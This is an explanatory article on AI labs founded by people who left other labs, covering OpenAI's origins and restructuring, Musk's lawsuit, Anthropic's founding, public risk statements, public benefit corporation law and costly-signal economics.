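# AI labs founded by people who left other labs, and the public risk statements their leaders signed

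## What breakaway labs and public risk statements are

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. Several of today's frontier labs began when people left an older lab, or set out to counter one, because they worried about how it handled the dangers of AI or who would end up controlling AI. Researchers and investors started OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021. Two of OpenAI's founders later started rival labs, Elon Musk with xAI in 2023 and Ilya Sutskever with Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

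A breakaway lab is a lab whose founders left another lab. In the cases covered here, they left mainly over safety or governance. OpenAI fits the term only loosely because just some of its founders came from the company they meant to counter. The people who run these labs have also warned the public about the AI they build. A public risk statement is a published text, signed by named people, that warns of dangers from AI or asks for action against them. The best known is a single sentence published in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three frontier labs signed it.

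### What it takes to start a frontier lab

To make a model, engineers collect huge amounts of text, code and images and use them to train a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the network predicts the data well. For the most advanced models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. Staff then train the network further on tasks and feedback, test it for faults and dangerous abilities, and sell access to it.

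Much of the knowledge needed to train large models is never published. Large training runs fail in ways that small ones do not reveal, and few people have managed one from start to finish. Most of those people already work at frontier labs, so a new lab has to recruit from existing ones, and a dozen colleagues who resign together can take with them a good part of what a competitor needs.

Researchers who leave an AI lab to start their own cannot take its chips with them. The new lab must pay for computing, electricity and salaries long before its first model earns anything, and each later model tends to cost more than the last. Hardly any founders can pay for this themselves, so the money comes from investors or large technology companies, who expect a return or some influence. Researchers who left because they thought commercial pressure had distorted their old lab's judgement will therefore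 probably face the same pressure when they first raise money.

### Loss of control and concentration of power

One of the two main fears in these disputes is loss of control, in which developers build systems that pursue ends nobody intended and that people can no longer correct or switch off. This fear is strongest for superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual tasks, because the usual safeguard against a faulty machine is a person who understands the machine better than it understands them.

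The other fear is that AI systems stay under human control, but only a few people control them. A chief executive or government in command of systems that can do most intellectual work might gain an economic or military lead that nobody else could check. A milder version of this fear doesn't require superintelligence: *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the possibility that frontier AI firms could hold substantial power over the political and regulatory system.

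The two fears call for different remedies, which causes much of the quarrelling in this history. People who mainly fear loss of control want fewer competitors and a slower pace, because a lab in a race has less time to test what it builds, while people who mainly fear concentrated power want more competitors. Starting a lab makes power less concentrated but may well worsen the race. Founders who hold both fears usually reply that the race will continue with or without them, and that a careful lab at the front of it can do more good than a careful critic outside.

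### Exit, voice and founding a rival

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from goes wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Economists favour exit. If enough customers leave, the firm loses money, and its managers either fix the problem or go out of business. Voice is more typical of politics, and it is messier because it can range from a mild complaint to a revolt.

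Hirschman argued that the threat of exit makes voice more effective, because managers listen more to people they could lose, but that actual exit can weaken voice. He used this to explain why the Nigerian railway kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had already switched to lorries, and those who stayed tolerated poor service. By the same reasoning, the staff most worried about safety at a lab are the most likely to resign, and each resignation leaves a workforce less inclined to argue.

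Founding a rival is a third option besides exit and voice. In an ordinary exit, a person joins an existing competitor or changes occupation, and the old firm loses only that person. When the person founds a competitor instead, the old firm must also compete with it for researchers, customers and capital, and the founder can put into practice the policy they could not get adopted at the old firm. Economists have formal models of when employees do this. The new competition has a drawback that did not arise when Hirschman's shippers left. If the founders object to haste, their well-funded company gives their former employer another reason to hurry.

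Public risk statements are an unusual form of voice because a chief executive who signs one, unlike an employee who signs an open letter to object to someone else's decisions, already has the power to change what his own company does. His audience must therefore be governments, competitors who would have to slow down at the same time, or the public. Since 2023, critics and defenders of these statements have argued about whether such a signature is a plea for help with a problem no company can solve alone or a way to look responsible without giving anything up.

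### Self-regulation, voluntary commitments and regulatory capture

The labs have responded to their own warnings mostly with self-regulation, meaning rules that companies set and enforce on themselves, alone or jointly, without legal compulsion. These rules usually take the form of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires. The argument for self-regulation is that companies understand their systems better than any official does and can revise a rule in weeks. But the company that writes a rule also interprets it and can repeal it, and a company that keeps a burdensome promise gives an advantage to competitors that never made one.

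The alternative is law, and the standard objection to it is regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the subject, the starting point for *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), gives a broader definition that covers any special interest and any form of state intervention. Capture happens because a few companies have a large stake in how officials word a rule, and they have the money and the experts to influence it. Members of the public are far more numerous, but each has a small stake and little reason to follow the drafting, so over time the rules drift toward what the companies prefer. *Law Proofing the Future*, drawing on a 2025 article by Thomas Metcalf, lists conditions that make the drift worse, all of which AI meets: fast innovation, an industry that knows much more than its regulator, and resources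 concentrated in few hands.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that regulatory capture doesn't require bribery. An official who needs to understand a frontier model will ask the people who built it, and will come to see the problem roughly as they do. The paper names education, medicine, finance, law and media among the industries whose income AI threatens, and any of them might also try to capture a regulator and turn it against AI.

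Both works use regulatory capture as a reason for caution about regulating AI, but the argument is weaker than it looks. An industry strong enough to shape a rule in its favor is often strong enough to block one, and blocking would seem to count as capture too under Dal Bó's broad definition. Capture is a reason to watch who drafts the rules, but it does not by itself show that a company's own promises would serve the public better.

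### Public benefit corporations

Some founders have tried to write their purpose into the company's legal form. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's law on these companies matters most because so many American companies register there. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the company to name at least one specific public benefit in its founding certificate. Directors must then balance that benefit with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

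Very few people can enforce the duty. Directors have no direct duty to the people the public benefit is meant to serve. Shareholders can sue over the balance only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, a 2% stake is worth $2 billion. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report or get an outside audit.

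Delaware first allowed public benefit corporations in 2013, but no court there ruled on their directors' duties until July 29, 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco describe the ruling in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A private company short of capital had struck a deal with two existing investors that would raise their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, claiming among other things that the directors had not properly tested the market for a better offer. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company materially affects, and its stated public benefit. He dismissed the claims,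 relying on a clause in the statute that protects informed, disinterested decisions unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" them.

This gives some protection to a lab whose founders fear investors, because its board could turn down the highest bidder on safety grounds and expect a court to back it. But a board that considered the same three interests and gave most weight to money could expect nearly the same deference, and the public would have no standing to object.

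### Costly signals

An insincere company can publish the same words as a sincere one, so anyone judging these promises needs some way to tell the two apart. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence worked on a version of this problem when he studied how employers can identify able job applicants if every applicant claims to be able. His answer was that an act can provide evidence that words cannot if it costs a sincere party less than *B*, the gain from being believed, and costs an insincere party more than *B*. Such an act is called a costly signal.

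*Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, by the MIT economist David Autor, explains the signaling model with small numbers, restated here in dollars. Suppose half of all applicants can produce $20,000 worth of work and the other half $10,000, and employers cannot tell them apart. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive. A year of it costs an able applicant $5,000 in money and effort, and a less able one $10,000. Employers offer $20,000 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and $10,000 to everyone else, so qualifying raises an applicant's pay by $10,000. Able applicants get the schooling because it costs them $7,500. The others don't, because it would cost them $15,000. Employers can now identify able applicants by their schooling, and nobody has a reason to behave differently.

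If the requirement is cut to about five months (0.4 of a year), the cost falls to $2,000 for the able and $4,000 for the rest. Everyone enrols, so employers can't use the certificate to identify able applicants. They can pay its holders only the average, $15,000, but that is still $5,000 more than applicants without it receive, so everyone keeps enrolling. Similarly, a statement that any company could sign without loss reveals little about the companies that sign it. The schooling is a waste even when it sorts the applicants perfectly, and in the same way a sacrifice by a lab might prove that its leaders mean what they say without making any AI model safer.

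Writers on AI policy often use a looser definition of a costly signal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes any statement or action that the sender would lose money, reputation or political standing by backing down from. Its brief on the subject sorts these signals by when the costs arise. A company that publicly commits to testing its models incurs them if it breaks the commitment. A company that builds testing facilities incurs them at the start, and one that agrees to lasting verification, such as accounting for the use of its chips, incurs them over time. Investing in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, costs money early on that the company may later recoup.

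CSET's definition and Spence's condition coincide only in some circumstances. A promise with a penalty for breach meets Spence's condition because it costs little for a company that intends to keep it and a lot for one that does not. This holds only if somebody notices the breach and enforces the penalty. Otherwise, the promise costs both companies nothing. Money spent in advance also fails to distinguish the companies if both spend the same amount and gain the same benefit.

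Leaving a lab to found another is ambiguous evidence of the founders' motives. They give up salaries, shares and standing, and some surely do so out of conviction. But they also acquire a large stake in a new company, which would tempt someone with no convictions. Better evidence is any limit they later accept that someone motivated by money would have refused.

### The labs and statements, by date

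| Date | Lab or statement | Who left where, or who signed what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it; Sutskever left Google |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and colleagues left OpenAI |
| March 2023 | Pause letter (*Pause Giant AI Experiments*) | Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and thousands of others signed |
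| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others signed |
| July 2023 | xAI | Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded it with researchers from several labs |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them |
| June 2024 | *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed |
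| June 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever and Daniel Levy left OpenAI and founded it with the investor Daniel Gross |
| February 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, who had left OpenAI in 2024, founded it with other former OpenAI staff |
| September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Dario Amodei published it; Altman and Musk publicly agreed |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed |

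## OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a counterweight to Google DeepMind

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Google already had a strong research lab, Google Brain, which it merged with DeepMind in 2023. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind before the sale and disliked the sale. He has said that he used to talk about AI late into the night with Google's co-founder Larry Page, and that Page didn't take its dangers seriously enough.

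On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The email is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

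A month later Altman suggested that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that required when it wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all." The founders never set up that committee, but it was an odd first remedy from people who objected to one company controlling AGI, since it would have given control to five people, including themselves.

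Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it made many of these emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The record is partial because both sides had reasons to be selective about what they released, and parts of the emails are blacked out.

OpenAI opened in December 2015 with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. None of its leading founders had left DeepMind over a dispute about safety. Only Ilya Sutskever, the research director, left a rival lab to join, and that lab was Google Brain. Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and John Schulman, Andrej Karpathy and Wojciech Zaremba came from doctoral programmes.

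The founding researchers gave up pay to join OpenAI. It first offered them $175,000 a year each, then raised that by $100,000 the day after launch because Altman had heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers. Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab, and turning it down was a costly signal in Spence's sense. The lab's backers gave much less than they had pledged. OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges because Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's spending, and he told Brockman he would cover whatever others didn't. By 2021 the lab had received about $133 million, including $38 million from Musk.

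### The 2015 open letter and the Asilomar Principles

Musk and the founders of DeepMind had signed the same open letter eleven months before OpenAI opened. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, was the first notable text on AI risk signed by people who would soon lead competing labs. Stephen Hawking and thousands of others also signed it.

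The letter called for more research into making AI systems do what people want, but it didn't ask any company to slow down or publish anything. An attached document listed open questions, such as how to prove that a program meets its specification and how to keep control of a system once it is running. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants the same month, which probably helped safety research more than his signing the letter.

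In January 2017 the institute gathered researchers and executives at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to draft principles for AI. It kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of attendees supported. Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever signed them. The fifth principle, on avoiding a race, is that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The last is that superintelligence should serve all of humanity rather than one state or organisation.

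The race principle addressed the right problem, but it doesn't define corner-cutting or specify who would check for it or how the teams should cooperate. Its signatories were already racing. In February 2016 Musk had told Brockman that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Signing the principles did not oblige Musk or Hassabis to change anything, and it did not lead their labs to set up joint safety standards.

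### The nonprofit form and the promise of openness

OpenAI's founding certificate, filed in Delaware, said that the organisation did not exist for anyone's private gain and would seek to open source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable". In its launch announcement, OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. As a nonprofit, it had no shareholders pressing for an early product. The founders also hoped that many people with AI of about the same ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

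That reasoning addresses the fear of concentrated power, but it makes loss of control harder to prevent. On January 2, 2016, Musk forwarded his colleagues a warning from a correspondent, whose name is blacked out, that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Sutskever replied within the hour. He wrote that if AI's abilities suddenly jumped, open publication would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build an unsafe system, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share in the benefits, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that publishing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

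OpenAI was then three weeks old. That spring, Brockman drafted a similar caution about dangerous technology for *Wired* but left out the remark about recruitment. OpenAI has since become much more closed. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever's argument covers safety but not the protection of a commercial lead.

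### Musk's bid for control and his departure in 2018

By the summer of 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computers they needed. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, and DeepMind's total expenses were $442 million. According to a message from Brockman, Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. But before the launch, Musk had told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

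They began to negotiate the terms of a for-profit company and fell out over who would run it. Brockman understood that Musk wanted 50–60% of the shares. Musk proposed appointing four directors himself and giving his three co-founders three seats, which would "unequivocally" give him initial control. He said this would change quickly, because he expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people and his share of the votes to fall to about a quarter.

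Sutskever and Brockman had second thoughts, and on September 20 they wrote to Musk and Altman. They pointed out that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motive.

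Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said the others could start something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. They kept OpenAI a nonprofit. In Hirschman's terms, the threat of exit had made Musk's voice effective.

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy, who by then worked at Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to the car company and using its revenue, and Musk forwarded the idea to Sutskever and Brockman as the only path with a chance of success. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that they and Altman rejected both the merger and Musk's wish for a majority stake. Musk left the board in February. OpenAI said publicly that his departure would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's AI work, which was true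 but omitted the quarrel over control. His donations had been the main source of leverage against a for-profit OpenAI, and OpenAI created a for-profit arm thirteen months after he left.

### The 2018 Charter and its clause on assisting a rival

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. Altman had sent Musk a draft, and Musk thought it sounded fine. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work (the draft had "creative work") and gives OpenAI the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It says that OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity and that safety and security concerns will reduce how much OpenAI publishes.

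OpenAI has committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". No other leading lab had made a similar promise, which would require OpenAI to give up its own attempt to build AGI first just when AGI was close.

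It is hard to see what would trigger the clause. Even if a rival were clearly ahead and said so, OpenAI would still have to judge that the rival shared its values and was careful. OpenAI's founders started it because they did not trust the lab then in the lead. The people who left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic had in turn lost trust in OpenAI, so the two companies that talked most about safety were unlikely to vouch for each other. If a rival were only slightly ahead, the condition might not be met, because labs keep their best results secret and OpenAI's managers could sincerely believe that they would finish first. Yet labs are most tempted to skimp on testing when the race is close. The clause works best when OpenAI is so far behind that it would lose little by standing aside.

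The definition of AGI leaves more room for argument. A model might outperform people at mathematics and programming but still be unable to run a warehouse, so anyone who wanted to keep competing could say that most work was still out of reach. The Charter also doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI to make the estimate. OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, were more careful when money depended on the same question. Their October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. They dropped the arrangements tied to AGI in April 2026.

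Rivals have no contract that would let them enforce the clause, and two leading companies that agreed to stop competing might face antitrust scrutiny. OpenAI's board is therefore the only body likely to invoke it, and there is no public sign that the board has come close to doing so on these terms. The clause could be binding if it had an agreed test for AGI and an outside judge. As written, it is a statement of what OpenAI's leaders thought in 2018 a responsible lab should be willing to do.

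### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. It said it expected to need many billions of dollars and had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. In the new "capped-profit" company, the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could own a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors had to sign an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came before their returns.

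Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and more than $13 billion in all. The board used its power over the company in November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive, but under pressure it agreed to reinstate him five days later. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to abolish the cap and release the company from the nonprofit's control. Investors had pressed for this. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, reserved the right to halve a $40 billion investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Former employees and others protested in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

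The two attorneys general allowed the final version on October 28, 2025. The company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Investors' returns are no longer capped. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received all the profit beyond the caps if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders imagined. It now has a minority stake, worth well over $100 billion, and can claim more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

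The foundation now controls OpenAI Group through its power to appoint and remove every director, so neither Microsoft nor the other shareholders can outvote it on who runs the company. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general obtained this term, which goes beyond the state's ordinary rules for public benefit corporations. A safety committee of the foundation can also halt the release of a model.

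In principle, this structure protects the mission better than an ordinary public benefit corporation would. Its weakness is that, as of April 2026, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people supervise and run OpenAI Group. The attorneys general are the only outsiders with real standing to object.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk seems not to have objected when OpenAI created the capped-profit company. Altman sent him the announcement in advance, and the published emails show only that Musk asked OpenAI to make clear he had no financial interest in it. In October 2022, after reading that the company might be worth $20 billion, he texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch". The following year he founded a competitor, xAI.

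Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case in June without explanation and filed again in August (Fortune, 2025). He argued that he had given his money to a charity on the condition that it be open source and remain a nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial. According to Particle News, she cited Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit".

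Musk's own conduct complicated his case. In early 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit arm, but the board refused (PYMNTS, *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*). In January 2026 he asked the court to make the nonprofit pay him more than $100 billion. OpenAI (2026) complained in a filing that he abandoned this request just before trial and sought new remedies. He then wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's own foundation, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the break-up of the for-profit company (Ruwitch, 2026). He also dropped his fraud claims, so only two of his original 26 claims went to trial (Fortune, 2026).

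After a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took about two hours to decide on May 18, 2026 that Musk had sued too late. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he had known of OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three years before he filed. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. DW reported that she told the court so much evidence supported the verdict that she had been ready to "dismiss on the spot".

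The first question on the verdict form was about timing. The jurors answered yes and had to stop there, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. The finding suggests that OpenAI had changed openly, since Musk could not have known of a hidden change by 2021.

Musk said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary written after August 10, 2026, explains that he had not yet done so because other claims remain open. He first needs a separate final judgment on the part he lost, and the judge had not ruled on his request for one. The remaining claims concern competition, including whether OpenAI and Microsoft kept investors and computing power away from xAI. The judge has expressed doubt about these claims because AI companies compete so fiercely. OpenAI has countersued, and a mediator she appointed in July is trying to settle the whole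 dispute.

### Whether OpenAI abandoned its mission

There has been no ruling on the merits, so the argument rests on the documents. Those who think OpenAI abandoned its mission can point to the secrecy about its models, the removal of the profit cap and the attempt in 2024 to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI answers that it never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that the mission required large amounts of capital. Its lawyers argued that advanced AI takes billions of dollars in computing (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*) and that OpenAI had to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026).

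The best evidence that OpenAI needed more capital comes from Musk. In December 2018, after he had left, he put its chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically, and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He had also been willing to make it a for-profit company if he controlled it at first. A nonprofit funded by donations would almost certainly have been unable to keep competing.

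But that reply assumes that OpenAI had to compete in building advanced AI. The Charter says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, but it also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build safe AGI. A smaller nonprofit that studied safety and published its results could have met the second standard without Microsoft's money, though it would have left Google further ahead, which the founders had set out to prevent.

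The need for capital also justifies the 2019 structure better than the later changes. The capped-profit company raised more than $13 billion from Microsoft while promising everything above the cap to the nonprofit. Later investors wanted better terms, and OpenAI might not have kept pace without their money. But by then other companies were trying to catch OpenAI, and being outspent by Google was a weaker excuse than in 2018.

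## Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and what they argued

Anthropic, one of the companies trying to catch OpenAI, was founded by people who had worked there. In December 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the whole staff in a video meeting that he and six colleagues were leaving. One of the six, the policy director Jack Clark, had just typed "I love you all" into the chat when OpenAI removed all seven from the meeting, closed their email accounts and locked their laptops.

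Kevin Roose described the scene in *The Atlantic* in September 2026, in an article that 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) summarises in Chinese. He found that the seven had already used a private Slack channel to discuss whom to recruit, where to raise money, how many chips they needed, and what to call the company. They code-named their talks with OpenAI "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many employees and what research material the group could take, how long they would avoid recruiting from each other, and whether they could criticise each other in public.

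OpenAI's announcement was much milder. Hospodářské noviny's *Výzkum, či byznys?* quotes a year-end message in which OpenAI told staff and journalists that Amodei and a handful of others were planning a project with more emphasis on traditional research. The group incorporated Anthropic in January 2021. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on making language models do what people intend, left around the same time but started a separate research organisation.

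### The seven founders

Some accounts list seven founders and others eight, depending on whether they count Benjamin Mann, an engineer who worked on GPT-3 and has been at Anthropic since January 2021. Anthropic acknowledged in its October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing that Mann is "often referred to as a co-founder". But Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that he does not belong to the company through which the founders vote together. Its seven members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* had already put the number of founders at seven in 2023.

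Daniela Amodei, Dario's younger sister, had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. Kaplan, a physicist, and McCandlish had studied how models improve with size, and Olah worked on interpretability. OpenAI was losing a team that already knew how to work together. According to Globes' *שני אחים, עיתונאי ויזם*, Brown and McCandlish had once shared a flat, Kaplan and McCandlish had worked together during their doctoral studies, and the Amodeis had managed the other five at OpenAI.

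### The founders' explanation

The founders say they left over safety, and told Vox they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. In a June 2026 interview at Stanford, Daniela Amodei said they saw leaving as a chance to build something, not only as a way to get away from a company they disagreed with.

Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that the group left OpenAI over a disagreement about how to commercialise AI, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He denied that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they opposed selling products, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3.

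An email that Amodei wrote in December 2017 is better evidence of why he left OpenAI than interviews given years later, because he had no rival company to promote at the time. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* describes the email, drawing on an article for which Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal documents. Musk was withdrawing his money, and five people told Roose that Brockman and Sutskever had come up with a "Countries Plan" to auction rights to OpenAI's future AGI among governments. The two men reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from private companies anyway, so OpenAI might as well sell it to them and use the money for research. Amodei wrote to them and other executives that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

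OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* had reported a slightly different version of the same episode six months before Roose. *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, The Decoder's summary of her article, lists the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council among the possible buyers. Because two reporters describe much the same dispute, there is little doubt that it took place, but it is less clear how seriously anyone took the plan.

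Roose also found that Amodei had tried to protect the Charter's clause on assisting a rival. During the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, Amodei wanted to prevent Microsoft from vetoing a future acquisition of OpenAI, since a merger was the most likely way for OpenAI to honour the clause. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree. This suggests that at least one senior person at OpenAI expected the promise to matter.

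### Power, credit and personal relations

Hagey's report, published in March 2026 and reprinted in Mint as *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, is less flattering to the founders. She interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. She accepts that safety was a reason for the split but also attributes it to rivalry over power and credit and to unresolved personal grievances.

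Amodei and Brockman had disagreed since 2016, when Brockman often visited the San Francisco house that Amodei shared with his sister and Holden Karnofsky. Urgente24's *La grieta de la IA* recounts an argument there about whether to tell the public how much AI would change the world. Brockman wanted to, but Amodei and Karnofsky wanted to talk to governments first. Later, Amodei tried to keep Brockman away from the language models and resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

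Amodei also came to distrust Altman. In 2018 Altman assured him that Brockman and Sutskever would have no authority over him. Harvey (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* that Amodei then discovered a private deal that gave them the power to fire him. During the private test of GPT-3, Altman sent him a list of approved customers, and Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned. In a 2020 meeting that ended in shouting, Altman accused the Amodeis of organising negative feedback about him to the board. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and never worked with Brockman again. OpenAI rejected both conditions.

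Most of this account comes from what unnamed people remembered five or more years later, when the two companies were bitter rivals and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. The broad picture is credible because Hagey and Roose both reported it, but the details of any one quarrel are much less certain.

The personal and safety accounts of the departure are compatible. If Amodei believed that Altman misled people about staffing and customers, he had reason to doubt what Altman would say about a dangerous model. His demand to report to the board fits both motives, because it would have given him more power and given the board a source of information that didn't pass through Altman.

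How he used power afterwards is slightly better evidence. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the seven founders' holdings in September 2026, and the largest is less than 2% bigger than the smallest. Someone who left mainly for personal power or credit would probably have kept a larger share for himself. Each founder's stake is nonetheless worth $17–18 billion, according to Globes, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity.

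### The founders' part in scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3

Critics point out that the people who left OpenAI over safety had done more than almost anyone to make its models powerful. In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal essay, "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that machine intelligence depended mostly on scale. In January 2020 he, Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* with six others. They measured how a model's error in predicting text falls as developers use more computing, *C*, to train it. If developers choose the model's size and the amount of data well, the error is roughly proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, so ten times the computing cuts it by about 11%. The gain is small, but the pattern was regular enough for a lab to predict the error of a much larger model before paying to train it.

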